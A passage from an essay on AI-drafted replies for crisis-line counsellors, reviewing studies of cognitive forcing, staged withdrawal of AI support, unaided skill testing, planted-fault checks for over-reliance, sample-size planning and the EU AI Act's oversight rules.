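Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those with no AI on meals where the AI was wrong. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. These averages imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, so some people seem to have missed or rejected good advice. The value of that trade depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad suggestion than to miss a good one.

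Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that writing first works better than having to ask for a suggestion. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a helpline that asked counsellors which interface they preferred might choose one that leads them to miss more of the AI's errors.

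The type of forcing question can matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first showed its plan for the work. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental effort, while asking both questions brought no clear extra benefit. Yet people found the "what if" question more helpful.

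For the draft to the man who lost his job, the more effective question would be "What does this reply assume about the client?" An attentive helper might answer that it assumes his main problem is telling his wife. But people reviewing a plan for a document have more time than a counsellor in a live chat, and they don't have to imagine how someone in distress will react to the result.

### Explaining before accepting

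A stricter form of forcing makes people show that they understand AI output before they can use it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this with 78 novice programmers, who had up to 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing courses. One group had no AI, another could insert AI-written code with a click, and a third had to explain the code before inserting it. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and gave guiding questions when the score was below 3. The third group needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass.

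The researcher then removed the AI, planted a fault in everyone's program and gave them 30 minutes to repair it.

| Group | Average time building | Score for working features | Repaired the fault without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 65% | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 92% | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with explanations | 65 minutes | 89% | 16 of 26 (62%) |

People who had to explain the code kept most of the speed gained from using AI and did far better on the repair than those with unrestricted AI. At first, 72 per cent of them called the explanation step annoying or an obstacle.

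The test may have favoured them, however. In the explanation step, they had to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the program keeps track of, and the planted fault was in that part of the code. They might have done less well on a fault that the question hadn't drawn attention to. They also got some teaching from the guiding questions that the other groups didn't get, and the repair followed immediately, so the result doesn't show how skilled they would be a week later.

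A service could likewise require counsellors to explain why a draft suits a client before they send it. But an AI marker might pass an explanation such as "He sounds lonely, and I want him to talk about his wife", which is reasonable but overlooks the possible risk.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) studied 297 adults, recruited online, who each wrote two workplace briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half of them had to think through metacognitive prompts (prompts about their own thinking) before the AI wrote anything. The prompts asked what they wanted to say, who would read it and how to divide up the task. Everyone had the AI for the second brief, but nobody saw the prompts.

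An AI marker scored the first briefs slightly higher when people had the prompts (an effect size of 0.29). Most of the advantage remained on the second brief, when no one had the prompts (0.21). Human raters, who marked a sample, also scored the prompted group higher on both briefs. On the second brief, people who had seen the prompts gave the AI clearer goals and broke the work down more, which may explain why the benefit lasted.

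This is evidence that participants learned to direct an AI, not that their unaided skill improved. The second brief also came in the same session as the first. About three days later, 65 per cent of those who had seen the prompts could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 per cent of the others. But only about half of the participants returned for this test, and remembering a topic is much easier than writing about it alone.

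The first brief took 28 minutes with the prompts and 16 without, while the second took both groups about 11. People with the prompts found the first task more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful, even though their work was better. On the second brief, 40 per cent of all participants largely pasted the task's wording into the AI as their instruction, despite a cash bonus for the best work. Kewenig and colleagues regard this as over-reliance. Many helpers would probably skip such prompts too if they were optional.

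In a short version, a counsellor might answer the question "What do you want this reply to do?" before seeing a draft. For the man who lost his job, the counsellor could type "check whether he is thinking of suicide" in a few seconds, then judge the draft against that aim.

### When a client is at risk

These steps all take time, which is the strongest reason not to use them on a crisis line. A 30-second wait would add almost two-thirds to the Dutch counsellors' usual reply time of about 47 seconds. The programmers had to give about 6.6 explanations each, which took a median of 14 minutes in total, or roughly two minutes per explanation. A client who has just said he has taken pills can't wait that long. On the Indian line, some counsellors complained of delays from editing drafts even without a forcing step.

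A service could reply that low-risk and high-risk moments need different settings. In an ordinary conversation about work, a counsellor might have to write a line before seeing the name of a suggested strategy or a draft reply. If signs of danger appeared, the software would drop that requirement, show the organisation's standard safety questions and alert a supervisor. Any such requirement should delay only the AI's wording, so that a counsellor who knows what to say can always write and send it immediately.

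Dropping the forcing step but keeping the full drafts would be risky, because the helper would then find it easiest to accept a draft when a mistake could do most harm. Some counsellors on the Indian line said the drafts were less accurate in severe cases and of limited use in detecting suicidality. Withholding drafts at those moments could also do harm, because an overloaded volunteer may freeze without one. Fixed safety questions give that volunteer something to send without relying on newly generated advice, though the volunteer still has to fit them to the conversation.

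Using different settings for risky messages also depends on the software recognising the risk. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 client messages carry a serious risk, and that the software catches 18 of them but also flags 49 harmless messages. Most of its 67 flags would be false alarms. That would be tolerable if the counsellor only had to read some safety questions and write the reply unaided, but disruptive if each false alarm called a supervisor away from another client.

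The two missed messages matter more, because the counsellor would still be in the low-risk setting with no warning on the screen. Counsellors therefore need a button that switches to the high-risk setting at any time, and they must keep reading for danger themselves. Software could easily misclassify a sentence like "I don't really see the point any more" as a remark about work.

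## Withdrawing assistance in stages, or delaying it until basics are learned

A service can change how much help a tool gives as the helper gains skill. In most plans, novices start with a lot of help and lose it in steps. In the opposite plan, they practise alone first and get the tool later. Much of the evidence on both comes from studies of physical skills, children's puzzles and programming.

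### Why scaffolding has to come down

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term scaffolding to describe how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid they couldn't have built alone. The education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, lists six things such a tutor does: get the child interested, simplify the task, keep the child at it, point out what matters, ease frustration and demonstrate. An AI draft demonstrates a reply and simplifies the task, but it doesn't point out what mattered in the client's message.

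Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that support counts as scaffolding only if it fades once the learner no longer needs it. He calls permanent support "distributed intelligence", meaning that the person and the tool do the task together. He doesn't regard this as inferior, since people couldn't do many kinds of work without computers. A customer-support agent whose software always looks up the refund rules is a reasonable example. But a helpline that doesn't plan to withdraw its drafts shouldn't call them scaffolding for new counsellors. The counsellors might still learn from the drafts, as some customer-support agents seem to have done, but the helpline would need to check whether they do.

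Pea also worries that learners may be "parroting" expert habits. Some science software makes students separate what they observed from what they inferred, and he asks whether they still do so without the software. Similarly, a counsellor who reflects a feeling whenever the screen shows "Reflect a feeling" may not know when to do it without the label.

### The guidance hypothesis

According to the guidance hypothesis, a theory from research on movement that Salmoni and colleagues published in 1984, frequent feedback improves performance during practice but harms later performance without feedback, because learners come to rely on it. If this is right, help should be reduced gradually.

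Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, had people practise moving to a target. Some received physical guidance and others were told the result of their movement, and each kind of help was either frequent or gradually reduced. People with frequent physical guidance remembered the movement worst. Both groups with frequent help were the least accurate on a test of whether the skill transferred. A full AI-drafted reply is more like physical guidance than like being told the result, because it steers the helper away from a mistake before they make it.

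Larger reviews give the hypothesis much weaker support. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found that reducing feedback had no significant effect, either during practice or later, and that the studies were far too small. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covers 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Those who received less feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations immediately and 0.21 after a delay. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

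The effect may also depend on the task. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found the predicted reversal only with particular laboratory tasks and extensive practice. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998), people learning slalom movements on a ski simulator benefited from frequent feedback. Counselling is a complex skill too, so a helpline that removes support quickly could do harm. Marschall and colleagues conclude more modestly that reducing feedback did no damage, so teachers needn't comment on every attempt.

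### Fading in CPR training

In *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fading support with a computerised trainer for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They randomly divided 60 people without systematic CPR training, mostly medical students, into five groups of 12, so the comparison between constant and fading support involves only 24 people.

Both of these groups practised on a manikin whose chest changed its resistance to guide their compressions. A headset showed a coloured ring over the chest to indicate whether they were pressing too deep or too fast. One group had full support in all three training rounds. The other had full support in the first round, help only when their performance slipped in the second, and brief warnings in the third. Everyone then did one round without support and a second one 30 days later. The table shows how accurately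 they met the target compression depth of 5 to 6 cm.

| | Constant support | Fading support |
|---|---|---|
| Last training round | 0.884 | 0.750 |
| Unaided, straight afterwards | 0.818 | 0.785 |
| Unaided, 30 days later | 0.730 | 0.748 |

The group with constant support did better at first, and the group with fading support did slightly better after 30 days. Compression rate accuracy followed the same pattern. The last training round would have misled an instructor, because the constant-support group led by 13 percentage points in that round but by only three as soon as both groups worked alone.

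In the later test, the fading group scored only 1.8 percentage points higher, which is about three more compressions at the right depth in a round of 150. Dong and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant, but they adjusted for each person's score in the immediate test. The constant-support group had scored higher in that test, so the adjustment widens the gap in favour of fading. The result is good evidence that the fading group lost less skill (3.7 points against 8.8), but weaker evidence that it ended up more skilled.

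The kind of support seems to have mattered more than whether it was withdrawn gradually. A group that trained with only an ordinary screen scored 0.497 after 30 days, far below both groups in the table.

CPR is a physical skill with a correct depth and rate, and learners can feel how far they have pressed. Nine of the 12 people in the fading group said they had come to rely more on bodily sensations. A counsellor has no comparable sense of whether a reply was right. Dong and colleagues limit their advice to training, and think a tool for real emergencies should probably keep providing support. If a trainee does worse with less help, a client might be harmed, which is not a risk when practising on a manikin. A helpline could therefore reduce support in practice chats before reducing it in live ones.

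### Deciding when to reduce support

Dong and colleagues used a fixed timetable, which is easy to run and hard to manipulate but doesn't adjust for how quickly each person learns. If every volunteer loses full drafts after four weeks, one who has handled 60 chats by then has probably kept them too long, while one who has handled six may lose them too early.

Basing the withdrawal of support on measured performance should mean that each person loses it only when they are ready. The best-known version is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. David Wood and two colleagues tested this rule in 1978 with 32 children. Hendrick reports very large effects, with d between 3.25 and 5.69, but each of the four teaching methods had only eight children.

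Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Children whose tutors used the rule did no better on their own afterwards than children taught only by demonstration, only by spoken instruction, or by a mixture of the two. Tutors followed their instructions about 69 per cent of the time, much the same as in the original, so worse tutoring probably doesn't explain the different result.

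The replication removes an important piece of evidence for adjusting help to success and failure, but it is much less informative about reducing an adult's support over months. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says the results don't mean that scaffolding never works, and that the timing and amount of help need more thought. According to Hendrick, Wood himself came to doubt that anyone could say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle.

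A rule based on performance also needs a suitable measure. Messages written with the tool are a poor one because they partly reflect the quality of the suggestions. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) suggest removing prompts according to a student's speed and accuracy on earlier tasks. In counselling, speed could be misleading, because a volunteer may get faster by asking fewer questions and would then lose support just as their work was getting worse.

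Learners can also game the measure. Woollaston and colleagues warn that students give superficial answers to get past an AI's checks. A counsellor who wants to keep receiving AI drafts could fail deliberately, and one eager to look competent could use a chatbot on their phone to write replies that are supposed to be unaided.

The third option is to let learners choose how much help they get. They may gradually reduce it themselves, because they know when they feel lost. *Decreasing the proportion of self-control trials during the acquisition period* (Patterson, 2011) describes earlier experiments on movement in which people asked for feedback often at first and less later. But letting learners choose seems to add little to learning. After correcting for selective publication, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) estimated that letting learners control their practice improved motor learning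 by only 0.11 standard deviations, and concluded that the benefit wasn't distinguishable from zero. *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous* (St Germain, 2023) also found no advantage.

AI may make the choice harder, because asking for a full answer saves a lot of work. In one study of 885 students, half switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when they had the option. According to Pea, people who don't yet know how to approach a task may also not know what help they need. An overconfident volunteer might turn the drafts off in the first week, and an anxious one might keep them for years.

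### A tutor that adds and removes help

In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite the study of 885 students, among others, as a reason not to build a tutor that only withholds answers. Their AI tutor, CoMeT, adjusts its help during a programming task. They divided each task into a few decisions, such as whether a bus fare at exactly 9:00 counts as peak or off-peak. The tutor first names the decision and points to where the learner can find the answer. If that doesn't work, it gives a more specific hint, and then works through a smaller problem of the same kind. If the learner still doesn't use the help, the tutor makes that one decision for the learner and moves on.

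If r is the current level of help, the rule after each round is

r → 1 if the learner used the help

r → r + 1 if the learner did not

The tutor adds one step of help after each failure and returns to the lightest help after a success. Hou and colleagues compared it with a tutor that answered or wrote code whenever asked and another that almost always replied with questions. The 131 adults in the study each did three Python tasks, using a different tutor for each task.

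| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Adds and removes help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner asked it to write something | 51% of sessions | 24% | 50% |
| Tutor put its own plan or code in the learner's workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
| Tutor gave away the full answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |
| Learner's frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

The adjustable tutor did much of the work, but mostly one piece at a time. People found it less frustrating than the tutor that only asked questions, and they reported putting more effort into their approach with it than with the tutor that answered on request.

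These results concern how people work while they have help, and don't show that they learned more. The researchers didn't test anyone without the tutor, and they analysed only people who had finished all three tasks. Hou and colleagues say that a study of learning would need a delayed test without the tool.

The study suggests that software should check whether a learner has answered its question before reducing help. Researchers examined 515 occasions when the tutor chose to reduce help, and only 282 followed an answer to its question. The others followed responses such as pasting in a program, saying everything was fine, or writing about a different decision from the one the tutor had asked about. When learners wrote about a different decision, the tutor later had to settle 65 per cent of the decisions still open, compared with 30 per cent after a full explanation of the right one. The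 65 per cent figure is based on only 20 decisions, but it makes sense that a long answer to the wrong question is a bad reason to reduce help.

The same mistake could happen in counselling. Suppose the software prompts a trainee to explain what the man who lost his job might mean by "I don't really see the point any more", and the trainee instead writes three thoughtful sentences about the man's marriage. A tool that scored answers on length or warmth would reduce its help when it should have repeated the question.

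### Locking the tool for a final attempt

A simpler approach is to switch the help off once, at the end. Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, describes software for adults learning to design AI services for their workplaces. Learners first write a response, which the software locks before coaching begins. They then develop and test a design with an AI coach. Finally, they respond to a new scenario while the software blocks the coach and hides their earlier work.

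Locking the first response preserves a record of what the learner could do before coaching. The new scenario makes it harder to reuse an answer the coach helped with. A helpline could copy both features in a practice chat by saving a trainee's first replies and blocking all suggestions for the last simulated client.

Kadir tested the system with 120 scripted run-throughs and no human participants. All 3,990 automated checks gave the expected result, and the software blocked every request for coaching during the final attempt. This is evidence that the lock works, but the tests did not measure whether anyone learns from it. The lock also covers only one program, so a learner could still open another chatbot or ask a friend.

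### Unaided practice first

Fading gives novices help from the start. The argument for delaying help instead is that people can judge a draft properly only if they already know how to write one. For example, some AI tools listen to a trainee doctor's appointment and draft the clinical note. Writing the note makes a trainee decide which symptoms matter and explain why one diagnosis is more likely than another. A trainee who has always started from an AI draft may not notice when its reasoning is weak. A hospital could therefore withhold the tool until a supervisor is satisfied with the notes a trainee writes unaided.

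Delaying the tool has drawbacks. Some note-writing is clerical and teaches little, so the trainee might reasonably write the diagnosis and plan alone while the tool records the rest. Beginners can also learn from good examples, as the expertise reversal effect suggests. And new agents at the software company progressed more slowly without the tool, which suggests that novices who work alone may do worse in the meantime.

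Experiments on "productive failure", in which people try a problem before being taught how to solve it, offer some support for starting unaided. Hou and colleagues, who review this research, say that the early attempt helps only if a later step draws the lessons together, for example by comparing the attempt with other cases. In the CARE trial, novice counsellors who practised without feedback became less empathic, which is another reason for caution. Delaying assistance is probably worthwhile only if a supervisor or software comments on the unaided practice.

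Results from other trials are mixed. In the patent-law trial, only senior lawyers gained in unaided work. This is consistent with the idea that people need the basics first, but senior lawyers differ from juniors in many other ways. Delaying AI help within a single piece of work seemed to benefit the science students who assessed their own drafts first, whereas the law students did better later if they had used AI early.

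None of these trials tested a delay of weeks or months, which is what a hospital or helpline would use. A short delay has little downside, so the present evidence is enough to justify trying one, but a ban of several months is harder to justify unless the novice will soon have to work without the tool.

The two orders can also be combined. A new counsellor could start with simulated clients and no suggestions, since a clumsy reply there hurts nobody, and get feedback on each reply. They would then get full drafts when they started seeing real clients, and the drafts would be withdrawn in stages.

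### An illustrative schedule for a new counsellor

Here is an invented schedule for that second part. Every week, the counsellor writes ten replies to simulated clients without the tool, and a supervisor marks each one pass or fail against a rubric, a written list of what a good reply needs. Eight passes move the counsellor to the next stage, and two failed checks in a row move them back one.

| Stage | What the tool shows in live chats | Simulated clients in the weekly check |
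|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full drafts | Ordinary problems, such as stress at work |
| 2 | Single sentences | Clients who reject sympathy or say very little |
| 3 | Strategy names | Clients who hint at suicide |
| 4 | Nothing | A mixture |

The checks get harder because the middle stages would otherwise make little sense. A helper who has already written eight good replies alone to the hardest clients does not need another month of single-sentence suggestions.

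Suppose the counsellor scores 6 in the first week and 8 in the second, and moves to single sentences. They score 9 in the third week and move to strategy names, but then score 6 and 7 and go back to single sentences. They next score 8, which returns them to strategy names (stage 3), and then 8 again, after which they work without suggestions. The process takes seven weeks. On a fixed timetable, the low scores in weeks four and five would not have changed the counsellor's stage.

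Ten replies are a small sample, though, so luck affects the result more than a supervisor might expect. The next table assumes that each reply has the same independent chance of passing.

| Share of the counsellor's replies that are good enough | Chance of passing a check | Chance of failing two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 69% |
| 70% | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% | 10% |
| 90% | 93% | 0.5% |

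A counsellor at exactly the required standard fails about a third of the checks. Passing a counsellor who is below the standard is a more worrying error, because that counsellor then loses full drafts too soon. A counsellor who writes only six good replies in ten has a 52 per cent chance of passing at least one of the first four weekly checks. If the service required two passes in a row, that counsellor would have only a 3 per cent chance of passing any given pair of checks, while one who writes nine good replies in ten would still have an 86 per cent chance.

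The total score can also hide a dangerous mistake, so missing a risk should fail the whole check. For example, a counsellor who doesn't ask a client about suicide should fail even with eight good replies. Fixed safety questions and access to a supervisor should stay in place at every stage, because they protect the client even when the counsellor no longer needs them to learn.

This schedule is a guess. The trials of HAILEY, Tutor CoPilot and the Alibaba assistant compared helpers who had the tool with helpers who did not, but none withdrew it in stages. To test the schedule, a helpline could randomly assign new counsellors to staged withdrawal, to full drafts throughout, or to several weeks of unaided practice before they get the tool. It would also need to record how clients fared throughout, because the schedule that produces the best counsellors after six months might give clients worse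 replies in the first month.

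## Measuring unaided skill in a training programme

Withdrawing support in stages only makes sense if a service knows what its helpers can do without the tool. Most services could easily record how often helpers accept suggestions, how fast they reply, how clients rate them and how good their messages are. But almost all of those records would come from work done with the tool on, so a training programme also needs to test helpers with it off.

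### What the usual records miss

A counsellor who used to accept 60 per cent of drafts and now accepts 40 per cent may have learned to write better replies than the software does. But a software update may also have made the drafts worse, or the counsellor may have had a run of unusual clients. Similarly, a rising acceptance rate could mean better drafts or less checking.

Speed with the tool can also be a misleading measure of unaided skill. The customer-support agents worked faster as soon as they had their tool, but took months to become faster without it. A manager who looked only at speed in the first month would have thought the agents had learned skills they had hardly begun to learn.

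Client ratings and supervisors' scores for sent messages partly measure the quality of the AI's suggestions. If the provider switched to a better model, every trainee's scores could rise without any improvement in their own skill.

Fan calls this problem the "stock–formation gap". Stock is the skill people already have and use AI to apply, and formation is the process of acquiring skill. Both can apply to the same person, such as a counsellor with ten years' experience of bereavement who has just met a first client who gambles. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations, mostly in skilled work, but don't show what people could do alone. Experiments on learning do test unaided performance, but on about a thousand people at most. For general-purpose assistants, Fan found no study that connected people's everyday use to their later unaided performance on any meaningful scale. A helpline's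 logs have the same gap, because they contain plenty of data on assisted messages (Y in Fan's notation) but none on the change in unaided skill (K1 − K0).

Assisted and unaided performance can move in opposite directions. Fan cites a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. Other things may have changed over the same period, but a school that saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving.

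### A usable set of tests

A training programme could fill the gap with five measurements, four of them without the tool:

| Test | When | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, tool off | Before the helper gets access | Starting skill, without which a later decline is invisible |
| Simulated clients, tool off | Every month | Slow decline, or a novice who has stopped improving |
| Delayed test, tool off | Some weeks after training ends | Whether the skill lasts |
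| Unfamiliar kind of client, tool off | Alongside the delayed test | Whether the skill carries over to new cases |
| Planted wrong suggestions, tool on | During simulated practice | Over-reliance |

Suppose a trainee scores 50 at baseline, 66 after three months and 63 on the delayed test, but only 52 with an unfamiliar client. The trainee has learned to handle the kinds of problem that came up in practice and has kept most of that skill, but is hardly better than at baseline with a new kind of problem. The monthly sessions alone would not have shown this.

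The unaided sessions need to resemble the assisted ones. Fan looked at data on 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI. A helpline should therefore use the same chat window, time limit and marking scheme with and without the tool. It should also vary the order of the simulated clients, because if a difficult client always came last, the lower score could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

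Monthly tests also give trainees practice. A trainee who writes ten replies alone every month may keep a skill that would otherwise have faded. This is good for clients, but it makes the tool look safer than it would be without the tests. To measure the effect of the tool itself, a programme could give some trainees only the baseline and delayed tests.

Whoever marks the replies shouldn't know which training the helper had or when the helper wrote them. Software can do some of the marking. Fan cites research in which language models scored answers to open-ended questions reliably enough with as few as fourteen items. A ten-minute practice chat yields about nine replies, so two chats might be enough, although a marker learns less from nine replies to one client than from nine replies to different people. Supervisors should still mark a sample by hand, since the software that scored the CARE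 trial was only moderately accurate.

Trainees may see the tests as a threat. Fan's proposal for studying students keeps the data away from graders and rules out basing serious decisions about students on labels of how they use AI. A helpline can't go quite that far, because it has to decide who is ready for the phones. It could use one announced test for that decision and report results from the other tests only as group averages.

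### Planting wrong suggestions

Unaided tests can't detect over-reliance on AI drafts, because trainees write their own replies in them. To measure it, a trainer has to put known faults into some drafts and see which faults remain in the replies trainees send. For example, one draft might mention the wife of a client who has said he is a widower. Another might recommend a support group that closed last year, although the trainee has the current list. A third might be kind and fluent but fail to ask about suicide after the client has clearly hinted at it. The set needs omissions as well as visible mistakes, since a helper can be good at catching one and poor at catching the other.

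The trainer should count a fault as caught only if the sent message corrects it, because a helper can edit a draft and still leave the fault in.

How a trainee handles sound drafts matters too. Suppose a trainee sees 20 drafts, five of them faulty. Someone who rejects all 20 sends none of the faulty drafts but gets nothing from the tool. Someone who sends 14 of the 15 sound drafts and corrects four of the five faulty ones is using it well.

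Some trainees should answer the same clients without an AI draft. Suppose 60 per cent of trainees given a faulty draft fail to ask about suicide, compared with 25 per cent of those without a draft. The faulty draft then accounts for about 35 percentage points of the failure rate. Reducing the other 25 points would require better training in judging risk, regardless of the software.

Five faults are too few to judge one person. A trainee who catches 80 per cent of faults in the long run has a 33 per cent chance of catching all five. The results are more useful when a service adds them up across a group.

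Trainees who know that a quarter of the drafts are faulty will probably check more carefully than they would in a live shift, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. A lower fault rate would make the test longer. If only one draft in 50 had a serious fault, as might happen with a good tool, a trainee would have to review about 250 drafts to meet five. Trainers should plant faults only in simulated chats, because in a live chat the client would receive any that the helper missed. They should reveal the faults afterwards so that trainees can learn from the ones they missed.

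### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Trainees' own reports of improvement may be unreliable, though they are much easier to collect than test results. A good AI draft makes the work feel easy, and people tend to take ease as a sign of skill. In the CARE trial, those who practised without feedback became more confident while their empathy declined. Louie and colleagues also cite evidence that AI feedback can raise confidence without improving skill, and they argue that a study of counsellor training should measure how well trainees judge their own performance.

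A programme can check how accurately trainees judge their own skill by asking them to predict their score before each unaided test. A volunteer who predicts 80 and scores 55 is more worrying than one who predicts 50 and scores 55, because the first sees less reason to ask a supervisor for help. Self-reports are also useful for finding out whether the training is tiring, confusing or unpleasant.

### How many trainees a comparison needs

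A service can test two training designs against each other, such as full drafts from the first day versus feedback after each reply, by assigning trainees at random and comparing their unaided scores at the end. The smaller the difference it hopes to detect, the more trainees it needs.

By convention, researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent threshold. With 80 per cent power, a study will detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. With a 5 per cent threshold, it will report a difference one time in 20 when there is none. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups (how far it typically strays by chance) is √(2/n) standard deviations. The expected difference d has to be 1.96 standard errors to reach the threshold, plus another 0.84 to reach it 80 per cent of the time:

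d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Rearranging gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Each group needs about 98 people if d = 0.4, and 31 if d = 0.72, which was the difference in empathy in the CARE trial. The formula divides by the square of d, so halving the expected difference quadruples the number of people needed.

The larger figure is safer for planning. The CARE trial compared feedback with no feedback, and two designs that both teach something will probably differ by less. It also tested people on the same day, before they had time to forget. If a fifth of trainees leave before the delayed test, a service that needs 98 per group at that test has to start with about 123.

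By the same formula, the CARE trial, with 94 people split about equally, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.58 or more. Detecting differences as small as those it found in reflections and questions would have taken between 300 and 400 people per group, so the trial doesn't show that feedback failed to improve those skills. Small studies are common in this field. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning, only 21 per cent of which had enough participants to meet minimum requirements. Fan recommends planning studies of people's ordinary AI use to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which would take thousands of people.

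### What a crisis line with 40 trainees could learn

A crisis line that trains 40 people a year can put 20 in each group. The table shows its chances of detecting differences of various sizes.

| True difference (d) | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 98 | 24% |
| 0.72 | 31 | 62% |
| 0.89 | 20 | 80% |

With 20 people per group, if one design were better by 0.4, a worthwhile improvement, the line would miss it three times in four. It might then conclude that the designs were equally good and choose the cheaper one. A positive result would also be misleading, because a difference has to reach about 0.62 to pass the threshold. If the line did detect a true difference of 0.4, it would overestimate it by at least half.

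The baseline test makes the comparison more precise because the researcher can adjust for trainees' starting skill. If baseline and final scores correlate at 0.7, the number of people needed falls by about half, to 50 per group for d = 0.4. The line could recruit that many in two and a half years, or in one year with two other lines of about the same size. Each line would have to randomise its own trainees so that differences between lines didn't distort the result. In a trial lasting several years, the tool might change completely by the end.

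Forty trainees are enough for some other questions. With the same correlation, the line could detect an average change of about a third of a standard deviation between baseline and final test across the whole group. This would not show what caused the change, but a decline would be a good reason to look closer. Planted faults would also measure over-reliance precisely enough to tell a serious problem from a small one. If each trainee met five, the line would have 200 chances to observe over-reliance. If trainees sent 60 of the faults, the rate would be 30 per cent, with a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

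### Who pays for lost skill

Suggested replies shorten a service's chats and queues immediately, but the harm from lost skill comes later and may never affect the service. Suppose, using invented figures, that unaided practice costs a helpline $1,000 per trainee and the extra skill is worth $600 for each year the trainee works as a counsellor. If the trainee leaves after a year, the helpline loses $400. If the trainee then works as a counsellor elsewhere for three more years, the practice is worth $2,400 in total, but $1,800 of that goes to other employers and their clients.

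In the economic model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), novices learn tacit skill, which is hard to put into words, by working alongside an expert. They have no savings, can't borrow against future skills and can't accept a wage below zero, so they can get training only in exchange for routine work. When software takes over some of that work, the best experts need fewer novices. Output rises at once, but some novices now learn from weaker experts and later become weaker mentors. The best experts have too little reason to prevent this, because they can't collect a share of what their novices would have earned.

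This can happen in the model even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall. The result reverses if software saves the best experts enough time to take on more novices. A helpline could use the time that drafts save to have supervisors review more trainees' chats, or to answer more clients. The model makes the simplifying assumption that every novice ends up exactly as skilled as their mentor. Ide says there is little direct evidence so far on whether AI is moving novices to different mentors.

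Volunteers fit the model in one respect, since they are unpaid and can't offer to work for less. If AI drafts make beginners' help less valuable, the helpline has less reason to spend a supervisor's time training beginners.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) quantifies the trade-off by simulating a firm up to 2035. In one scenario, the firm gives juniors a fifth of the work its AI doesn't cover and has them do it unaided. The juniors' skill in 2035 is 0.48 on the model's scale instead of 0.39, but the firm has a visible shortfall in quality on 4 per cent of its work every year. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are weak evidence about any real firm. Still, a manager facing that choice would see the shortfall in every annual report and might leave before the firm benefited.

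Firms could also hire fewer juniors. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI differs from earlier office technology because firms often use it for the simple intellectual work that juniors used to learn from. Studies that Ide cites find weaker employment among young workers in occupations more exposed to AI, though they measure jobs, not skill.

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests a different career path for customer-support staff, in which juniors supervise and correct AI. They could start by handling calls, then move on to difficult cases, checking quality, designing AI conversations and finally running a team. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this. This path would change what juniors practise, because they would spend more time judging the AI's answers and less time dealing with customers. A planted-fault test would suit that job,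 but someone would still have to check whether the juniors could handle an angry customer alone.

### What the rules ask for

Employers with little incentive to measure unaided skill might do so if the law required it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a requirement in its rules for "high-risk" systems. Its rule on human oversight, published online by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. A counsellor who knows about automation bias may still fail to resist it and send a faulty draft.

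The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention testing these people, though one could argue that a person who can't write a decent reply isn't competent to judge one. It also requires organisations to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would preserve a record of assisted work.

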